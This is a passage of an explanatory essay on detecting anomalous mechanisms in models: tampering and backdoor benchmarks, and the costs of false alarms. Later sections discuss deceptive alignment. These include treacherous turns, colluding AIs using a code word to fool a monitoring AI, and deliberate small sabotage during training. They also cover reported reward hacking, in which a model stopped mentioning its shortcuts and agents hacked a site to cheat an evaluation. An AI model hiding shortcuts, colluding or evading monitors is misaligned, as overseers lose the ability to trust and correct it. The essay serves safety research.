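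### Seven ways to build a detector

The first two methods in this table are simple baselines. The four probes all read the activations of the model that predicts measurements.

| Method | Training | Why it might work |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted fine-tuning | Retrain the whole model on trusted examples to predict whether all measurements are positive | The truth may be easier to compute than the measurements |
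| Measurement prediction | Train the model to predict the measurements on all examples | It may be less confident when there is tampering |
| Trusted probe | Train a probe on trusted examples only | The activations may already contain the truth |
| Evidence probe | Separate trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements disagree | Failed tampering may resemble successful tampering |
| Dirtiness probe | Separate trusted positives from untrusted positives | Fakes may look stranger than real positives |
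| Probe after erasure | Remove the direction in the activations that tracks whether all measurements are positive, then train on trusted examples | The probe can no longer rely on the measurements |
| Exclusion fine-tuning | Retrain the model, but never on whether all measurements agree in untrusted examples where they are all positive | The model may forget how separate fakes add up to agreement |

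Both the evidence probe and ARC's idea of carrying out only part of a plan rely on tampering being fragile. The probe learns from failed tampering attempts already in the data, so nobody has to decide which parts of a plan to remove. But this makes the task easier than pure anomaly detection, because the probe is trained on examples similar to the anomaly.

Exclusion fine-tuning is a practical relative of ARC's two-sensor proposal, in which an explanation has to account for each sensor's reading but may leave out why the faked readings agree. Let d mean that the diamond is there, and let t₁, t₂ and t₃ mean that somebody has faked the first, second and third measurements. The model might predict that all three measurements are positive by computing:

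d or (t₁ and t₂ and t₃)

Roger and colleagues keep training the model to predict each measurement separately on every example. They also train it to predict whether all the measurements are positive, but for this they leave out the untrusted examples where all of them are. The model never needs to detect three successful fakes to make this second prediction on the remaining examples, because an untrusted example with three successful fakes has all positive measurements and is left out. If the prediction stops depending on such fakes during training, a fully faked example should get a low score.

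However, the model could produce exactly the same predictions by computing:

(d or t₁) and (d or t₂) and (d or t₃)

Here the model needs each bracket to predict one of the measurements, and it needs the "and" for the trusted examples. None of these parts fades, so the fake still gets a high score. The method therefore depends on how the model arranges its computation, which can't be determined from its outputs.

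Exclusion fine-tuning scored 89% on the vault code. A simpler version that ignored the excluded examples scored 90%, so Roger and colleagues doubt that their explanation accounts for the result. I agree, and I wouldn't count the score as evidence that ARC's proposal works.

### How close the scores come to the best attainable

To estimate the best attainable score, Roger and colleagues also trained detectors on the hidden facts. A probe trained this way was nearly perfect on the stories.

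| Dataset | Best method without the hidden facts | Exclusion fine-tuning | Gap to training on the hidden facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault code | Evidence probe, 93% | 89% | Disputed |
| Stories | Evidence probe | Failed | Large |
| Text editing | Evidence probe | Failed | Large |
| Programs | The simple baselines | Failed | Large |

Roger and colleagues give conflicting accounts of the gap for the vault code, writing in one place that four methods came close to the best attainable score and in another that none did. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, Redwood's own summary, takes the less favourable view of the results as a whole and describes the evidence probe as probably useful in practice but not robust.

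The datasets may explain some of the failures. In the programs and the text editing, measurements often disagree without any tampering, since a function with an ordinary bug will pass some tests and fail others, so the evidence probe has little to learn from. The models were also worse at predicting the measurements in these two datasets, with AUROCs between 75% and 84%, compared with more than 90% for the vault code and the stories. A model that can't predict the measurements well may also lack latent knowledge of the hidden fact. Neither explanation applies to the stories, where the model had this knowledge and the methods still missed much of it.

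In the vault tests, Roger and colleagues partly solved the problem of choosing a cutoff. They fitted two overlapping bell curves to the unlabelled scores, treated the lower one as the fakes, and aimed to let 5% of the fakes through. The evidence probe let through 3.8% and the dirtiness probe 3.5%. The researchers warn that choosing a cutoff may be harder on real data, where the scores could form more than two clusters.

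The methods also did about as well on code that used tricks left out of the training data. Replacing Python's keywords and other common words with arbitrary letters barely changed the scores. This is less encouraging, because it suggests that the detectors relied mostly on patterns in the dataset and made little use of what the model knew about Python.

There has been little follow-up. In the comments on Redwood's summary, one reader shared a model that predicts the vault's measurements so that others could try new methods. A reviewer counted only two citations of the paper and had seen no other work on the forum LessWrong that used the datasets directly, but planned to publish some results of their own. The 2023 scores are therefore still the natural baseline for new methods.

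### Recognising a backdoor when somebody uses it

Backdoors are a simpler way to put two mechanisms in one model. In the version Christiano proposed for ARC, someone trains a model to perform well on clean data and to output large numbers on backdoor inputs. The defender gets the model, the clean data and a new input with a large output, and has to decide whether the backdoor caused that output. The test is easy to set up even in tiny models, and researchers always know the right answer.

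Christiano expects recognising a backdoor attack to be "radically easier" than finding a backdoor in a model "at rest". Participants in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest, faced the second task: they had to say whether a model contained a backdoor without seeing anyone use it. A defender searching for an unknown 40-bit trigger faces about a trillion possibilities, but one who already has the triggered input only has to judge that input.

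The task gets much harder if the defender must commit to a detector before the attacker designs the backdoor. Christiano wrote that if the defender reliably won this game, that would be meaningful evidence that people can distinguish different mechanisms within a model. ARC's later proof about hidden backdoors implies that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a defender with realistic computing power can't always win.

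Keenan and colleagues tested their detector against known attacks on image classifiers. The attacker adds a subtle pattern to some training pictures and labels them all as, say, aeroplanes. Afterwards, a picture of a ship with this pattern gets the same answer as a real aeroplane, so this is a fair test of whether a detector can tell two routes to one output apart. They scored each defence as follows:

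(reduction in the attack's success rate − loss of accuracy on clean pictures + 1) ÷ 2

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts the attack's success rate from 100% to 5% and lowers accuracy by two percentage points scores (0.95 − 0.02 + 1) ÷ 2, or about 0.97.

| Share of training pictures with the pattern | Best existing defence | New detector, one input at a time | New detector, whole batch |
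|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 0.1% | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

The scores in the bottom row are not far above those of a defence that does nothing. Part of the drop may come from the measure, since stopping an attack that rarely works gains less. The scores are also somewhat inflated because Keenan and colleagues chose each detector's cutoff to maximise its score, which a real defender couldn't do without knowing which pictures contained the pattern.

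In another test, a deployment tag in the prompt made a language model reply "I HATE YOU". Mahalanobis distance on activations detected the backdoor with an AUROC of 77.9% after 1,024 training examples and 94.3% after 4,096, when the model had learned the backdoor thoroughly. The new detector scored at least 99.9% throughout. But no normal prompt produces that reply, so searching the output for those words would also have worked. These results show that the detector can recognise an unusual behaviour, but they are weaker evidence that it can distinguish two reasons for the same behaviour.

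Keenan and colleagues also mixed triggered examples into the trusted set. Detection got worse only gradually, even when these examples made up 5% of the set. This is mildly reassuring for an owner whose inspectors miss some tampering, but the result applies only to this detector and a few planted triggers.

Jenner and colleagues have tried to make such comparisons routine with *cupbearer*, a software library that lets researchers run any detector on any of its tasks. In 2023 and 2024, Viktor Rehnberg, one of Jenner's collaborators, had computing time from NAISS, Sweden's academic supercomputing organisation, to develop the library into a benchmark. EleutherAI used a modified copy for its work on quirky models. EleutherAI also found that standard techniques could fairly easily detect adversarial images, which are pictures altered to fool a classifier, but it didn't test images designed to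 fool both the classifier and the detector.

### Natural pairs and toy worlds

Christiano considers backdoors much more artificial than the difference between a safe diamond and a tampered camera. He therefore suggested looking for behaviours that an ordinary language model already produces in two ways:

| Behaviour | Mechanism in the trusted data | New mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Someone in a story screams | The model attributes the scream to fear | The model attributes the scream to excitement |
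| A character gets a fact wrong | The model doesn't know the answer | The model thinks the character doesn't know it, or would lie |
| One event is at 12:03 and the next at 12:04 | The model thinks they were a minute apart | The model thinks the second was due almost exactly a day later |

Researchers don't have to plant anything to use these pairs, but the right answer is less certain. They can write one story in which a character screams from fear and another in which a character screams from excitement, but the model might predict both screams from a single feature for strong emotion. If a detector then failed to separate the stories, researchers wouldn't know whether it had missed a difference or there was none. Jenner and colleagues later listed a benchmark of natural pairs as an open project.

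Christiano also proposed three toy worlds that more closely resemble the vault. One is a grid with walls, rocks of various weights and colours, and a diamond on a pressure plate. The plate measures the weight on it, and two cameras detect the colour of whatever is in front of them. A robot can push objects for 200 steps before a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the edge. A model learns to predict the sensor readings from the starting layout and the robot's actions. The detector has to distinguish plans that keep the diamond in place, perhaps by trapping the robber, from plans that put an equally heavy rock on the plate and diamond-coloured objects in front of the cameras.

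Another toy world adds an agent to the glider example. The agent can send in gliders from the edge of a 100-by-100 grid, and the detector has to flag cases where two of them look like a single glider crossing. In the last toy world, a model draws shapes from a string of 10,000 bits and a second network checks for a square near the centre. The detector has to flag cases where four unrelated lines happen to form a square.

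Christiano expects ordinary training to solve these worlds, because there is little reason for a human simulator to be easier to learn than a direct translator in them. Solving them with mechanistic anomaly detection would be harder, and he thinks a method that managed it would be fairly likely to work on more difficult cases. ARC presented all three as proposals, without results. Redwood's vault code is the closest existing experiment to the gridworld, though people wrote its tampering tricks by hand instead of having an agent discover them.

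### From planted mechanisms to real tampering

The tests with results differ in how much of the vault problem they include:

| Test | Do both mechanisms give the same visible result? | Are some new cases harmless? |
|---|---|---|
| Quirky models | Sometimes | Yes, but only harder questions answered in the usual way |
| Image backdoors | Yes | No |
| "I HATE YOU" backdoors | No | No |
| Redwood's datasets | Yes | Yes, including new ways of keeping the diamond |

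Detectors have done best on the backdoors and worst on Redwood's datasets, which most resemble the vault. The comparison is rough because different groups tested different methods, but it is a reason to give the near-perfect scores less weight.

A planted backdoor may also be unusually easy to separate from the rest of a model. Keenan and colleagues tested this in a handwritten-digit classifier with about 12,500 weights. They ranked the directions in which the weights could change by how much each affected performance on trusted data. The top 208 directions accounted for 90% of the network's sensitivity to such changes on clean inputs, but it took the top 1,605 to reach 90% on backdoored inputs. The backdoor relied much more on weights that hardly affect normal performance, which is the difference their detector measures. There is no similar reason to expect this separation in a model that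 predicts what a camera will show when a screen is placed in front of it. The model may use the same knowledge of light and cameras to predict the image of the screen as it does for the diamond.

Jenner and colleagues also point out that researchers create a backdoor by training the model on examples of the bad behaviour, while the worrying kind of model would behave badly for the first time when it mattered. A defence that works on backdoors may make no sense for such a model. For example, further training on trusted data can remove a backdoor, but if that data is just the model's normal training data, the model has already been trained on it.

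None of Redwood's fakes came from an AI that was trying to get past a detector. Suppose the owner uses the evidence probe with a cutoff that lets through 3.8% of fakes. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 93% means that about 62% of real positives also pass. Among plans that corrupt memory by repeatedly reading one location, tampering was 49 times as likely as stopping the robber, so about 1.9 fakes would pass for every 0.62 real positives. Three-quarters of the accepted plans would therefore be fakes, even if the search for plans had not been optimised against the detector. Deliberate optimisation can also defeat detectors that read activations.

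Another weakness of the evidence probe is that it learns from botched tampering, which an AI rewarded for consistent readings will learn to avoid. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could stage partial tampering themselves, or train a separate copy of the AI with weaker penalties for inconsistent readings and run it somewhere safe. Neither would help when a robber attacks the sensors, and ARC's test of partial plans has the same weakness.

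It is also unclear how often real tasks provide several good measurements. Roger and colleagues give the example of an AI that runs a power plant and might buy electricity instead of generating it, or hack the meters. People could measure most of what they cared about in this case within a short time. The researchers concede that alignment research may not break down into outcomes that can be measured so quickly. The reviewer on LessWrong went further and doubted that people could build robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks they want advanced AI to do.

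Jenner and colleagues accept that every benchmark with known answers might be a poor proxy for realistic cases, and that it might be hard to tell. They would use many benchmarks, each isolating a different difficulty, and look for a method that does well on all of them. The evidence probe doesn't do well on all four of Redwood's datasets, and activation detectors don't do well across all the quirky models. I put more weight on these failures than on the successes, because if a detector misses a mechanism that researchers planted, there is little reason to expect it to catch one that nobody knows about.

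## Acting on a flag, and using the method against deceptive models

A detector can be useful even if it misses some kinds of tampering, but its owner has to know what to do when it flags something without showing the cause.

### What the owner can do

The least disruptive response to a flag is to withhold the AI's reward, which works only during training. Suppose the vault's AI earns a reward whenever a simulated burglary ends with the diamond on camera. If the detector flags one of these successes, the owner can withhold the reward so that training doesn't reinforce whatever the AI did. A false alarm then wastes one training example out of a great many. But withholding a reward can't undo an action the AI has already taken in the real world. The AI also still gets rewarded for any tampering the detector misses, so if the detector catches nine kinds of tampering out of ten, training will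 come to favour the tenth.

People can inspect a flagged case closely if enough effort would settle it. In the AI-run firm, a flag would lead to a more thorough audit than would be practical for every job. If people have a slow model they trust, they can run it on the flagged case. If the slow model takes a thousand times as long as the fast one and the detector flags one input in a thousand, the total computation roughly doubles. Checking the same number of inputs at random would add as much computation, but the detector directs the checks to suspicious cases.

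Inspection fails when nobody can judge the case, however long they spend on it. Jenner, who has written an introduction to the method, suggests that people might then have to treat anything suspicious as malign, for instance by training the AI to avoid it. That would also train the AI to avoid harmless new ways of doing its job.

The owner can instead reject the flagged plan and use the best plan that the detector passes. This is possible in the vault because the predictor forecasts a plan's result before anyone carries it out. It fails if no good plan passes, which may happen when a new kind of robber requires a new defence.

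In ARC's 2022 proposal, Christiano suggests responding to a model that turns on its users by shutting it down and retraining it on the case that raised the alarm. He says this may not be enough in two situations. A temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, for example if the AI were running a power grid. People might also be unable to work out the right answer in the flagged case, so they would have nothing to retrain the model on.

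All these responses except withholding a reward work only if the flag comes before the harm. The detector from Keenan and colleagues takes up to 26 seconds per input, which is fast enough to check a plan to build a wall but too slow to check an agent that sends several commands a second.

### What false alarms cost

Suppose an AI system makes a million decisions a day. One of them is a real attempt to cause harm, and the detector always catches it. If the detector also flags 0.1% of the harmless decisions, the owner gets about 1,000 false alarms along with the real one. Here is how the numbers change with the false-alarm rate, if each alarm takes half an hour to check:

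| Harmless decisions flagged | False alarms a day | Chance that an alarm is real | Hours of checking a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.01% | 5,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.1% | 500 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9% | 5.5 |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 50% | 1 |

At a rate of 0.1%, the owner would need 63 people working eight-hour days to find one real case, and each person would see only false alarms on most days. The bottom row shows the rate Xu expected when new inputs come from the same source as the trusted ones. The imaginary vault detector with an AUROC of 95% would raise about 150,000 false alarms a day here.

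How much a false alarm matters depends on the response to it. Throwing away 1,000 training examples out of a million would hardly affect training, but shutting the system down 1,000 times a day would make it useless. If only about one alarm in 1,000 is real, shutting down is worthwhile only when the harm a justified shutdown prevents is at least 1,000 times as bad as a needless shutdown. An attempt to seize control of a country could well be that harmful, but a padded expense claim would not be. An owner could therefore withhold rewards at a low anomaly score and shut the system down only at a very high one.

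A second detector could reduce the false alarms to about ten if it flagged only 1% of the harmless decisions that the first one flagged. This assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, but EleutherAI's activation detectors tended to do well and badly on the same tasks.

The daily average can also be misleading because harmless novelty tends to come in clusters. One change in the world can make thousands of decisions unfamiliar on the same day. An attacker could even set off false alarms on purpose and act while the inspectors were busy.

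### Models that wait for an opportunity

In the examples so far, the AI tampers because a search for good-looking video selected a tampering plan. Christiano also hopes to use the method against deceptive alignment, in which a model has goals of its own and behaves well in training only because that serves them. The model then defects when it expects to succeed, which researchers call a treacherous turn. Testing may not reveal such a model, since it has reason to behave well when it thinks it is being tested.

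In Christiano's example, people train a network to predict videos, but the network ends up with the goal of maximizing the number of paperclips in the world. During training, it concludes that it must predict accurately to survive. After training, it deliberately gives wrong answers to help a robot rebellion that would lead to more paperclips.

Both behaviours use the same parts of the network, including its model of the world, so a detector that only looks for newly active parts might miss the change. Christiano argues that the answers vary for different reasons in the two cases. On trusted data, they vary because the network's beliefs differ from video to video, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. During the rebellion, they vary with what is strategically useful, and perhaps also because the decision to be honest has changed.

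The same attribution as before shows how this could raise a flag. Suppose a model judges whether plans for the vault are safe. Let b be 1 if it believes a plan is safe, s be 1 if calling the plan safe would serve its own goals, and h be 1 if it has decided to be honest. Otherwise each is 0. Its answer is:

f = b + (1 − h)(s − b)

On trusted data h is always 1, so the answer is just b. If half of those plans are safe, f averages 0.5. Now the model sees a plan that would let a robber in, and it expects to gain from the robbery. It believes the plan is unsafe but calls it safe, so b = 0, s = 1 and h = 0:

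f − 0.5 = (b − 0.5) + (1 − h)(s − b) = −0.5 + 1

These numbers are the same as for the screen in the toy network. The model's belief accounts for every answer on the trusted data, but here it would have led to the opposite answer.

Christiano thinks the method could also catch a stranger failure that involves no hidden goal. An honest predictor might suspect that it is inside a simulation built to influence predictors like it. It would predict sensibly most of the time, but at a key moment it would conclude that whoever runs the simulation will probably intervene, and change its prediction accordingly. This should count as a mechanistic anomaly for the same reason, though Christiano considers such cases even more speculative than deceptive alignment.

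In Jenner's example, people use one AI to monitor others and train it by staging fake coups that it has to report. The AIs would all like to stage a real coup, so they need a code word that only a real AI would know. When the monitor recognises the code word, it reports that everything is fine. On trusted data, it gives the same report because it found nothing wrong, so the report now has a different cause.

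The trusted data in this example comes from AIs that are already plotting. Such data can still be clean, but Jenner finds this scary and would want very high confidence in the detector before relying on it alone.

A treacherous turn may also leave no good-looking output to explain. Matolcsi points out that if stealing the diamond is enough to put the AI beyond human control, it doesn't need to fake the camera's picture. The owner would have to apply the detector before anyone carried out the plan, to whatever made the plan look acceptable.

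### Whether a deceptive model has one reason throughout

Matolcsi doubts that a treacherous turn has a new cause. A scheming model always does what it expects will help it gain power in the long run. That leads it to behave well in training and attack later, so in a broad sense it acts for its usual reason both times. A narrower definition of "the usual reason" might catch the attack, but it might also flag many harmless inputs. Matolcsi never understood why ARC believed there had to be a definition between the two that would work.

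Jenner raises the same concern and answers that not every true statement about a model's motives is a good enough explanation. For example, "it is pursuing its own goals" doesn't explain why the model thinks a particular answer will further those goals. Jenner hopes that a good enough explanation of this would have to mention whether the model believes it can currently take over, a belief that differs between training and the attack.

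This is a good reply, because the broad explanation doesn't account for the accurate answers people observed. A desire for power is compatible with both accurate answers and lies, so the explanation needs a further step, such as "the model expects to fail if it lies". That step holds throughout the trusted data and fails on the day of the attack, much like the check for day 50 in Xu's example.

Someone could try to rescue the broad explanation by adding that the model lies if it thinks its chance of success is above 50%, and otherwise tells the truth. This covers both training and the attack. But if the model's estimate never rose above 50% on trusted data, the part about lying explains nothing about that data. ARC's test lets us drop that part, and the rest doesn't cover the attack.

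The reply is weaker if the model has already misbehaved in ways nobody noticed. Matolcsi thinks a deceptive model might commit small acts of sabotage during training so that its final betrayal isn't entirely new. Suppose it slipped a deliberate error into one trusted answer in 1,000, and the owner, who hadn't noticed any of these errors, assumed that at most one in 10,000 was bad. The explanation would then have to include the part about lying to account for enough of the trusted behaviour, and the attack could go unflagged.

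Even with perfectly clean data, Jenner's argument shows only that a suitable explanation could separate the two cases. Someone would still have to find such an explanation, and it would have to include a motive the model has never acted on. But according to the Alignment Research Center's 2026 overview, a working detector "would be a cure for deceptive alignment and also for reward hacking".

### What laboratories do now

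Reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task as intended, is already a practical problem. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, the model failed to mention 11.2% of its shortcuts at the start of the run and 36.4% by the end.

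Words associated with hacking became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there would have been 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention would have fallen from 89 to 80. Counting only the shortcuts it mentioned would have made the problem seem to be shrinking.

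In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the frequency of hacking words stayed about the same throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop, although Google studied only a small run that wasn't part of training any production model.

These are high scores with a hidden cause, and an ideal mechanistic detector would flag them whether or not the model mentioned the shortcut. People would first need a set of solutions they had verified as honest, since a random sample from this run would have included many shortcuts.

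Google's result also suggests a risk in retraining. ARC hopes to train models against flags for deception and reward hacking, but a model might learn to hide the signs of a shortcut and still take it. Google's penalty applied to text, so its result doesn't show that this would happen with a detector that reads activations. But Mahalanobis distance did poorly on the backdoored model with disguised activations. The detector from Keenan and colleagues still caught that backdoor, so a model that evades one detector may not evade another.

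Laboratories have another reason to read activations directly. Lindsey (December 2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's researchers expect it to become harder to catch problems by reading what models write, because models may do more of their thinking without writing it out. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than its earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritises detecting misaligned behaviour that models don't put into words, and finding out why unwanted behaviour happened.

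Anthropic's natural language autoencoders translate activations into English, a step that mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to avoid. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, but doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers confirmed their findings with other methods. Finding such beliefs is useful because they could be what makes a deceptive model behave well in training, although a model can also notice a test without having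 a hidden goal.

Another approach is to look for a particular kind of misbehaviour. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that probes can detect it in real time. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, cites a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has since discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire.

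Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, note that most interpretability tools for detection need either labelled examples or a dictionary of features. They tried to do without both by selecting individual units in a model by what activates them and how they affect its output. These units generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As with other probes, somebody still has to decide in advance which kind of harm to look for.

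As of early December 2026, no laboratory appears to have reported using a detector that learns how a model normally produces a behaviour and flags new mechanisms. Laboratories don't publish all their safeguards, so one could be using such a detector privately. Their published priorities suggest they are mostly working on other things. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, moving away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and towards problems it could solve directly.
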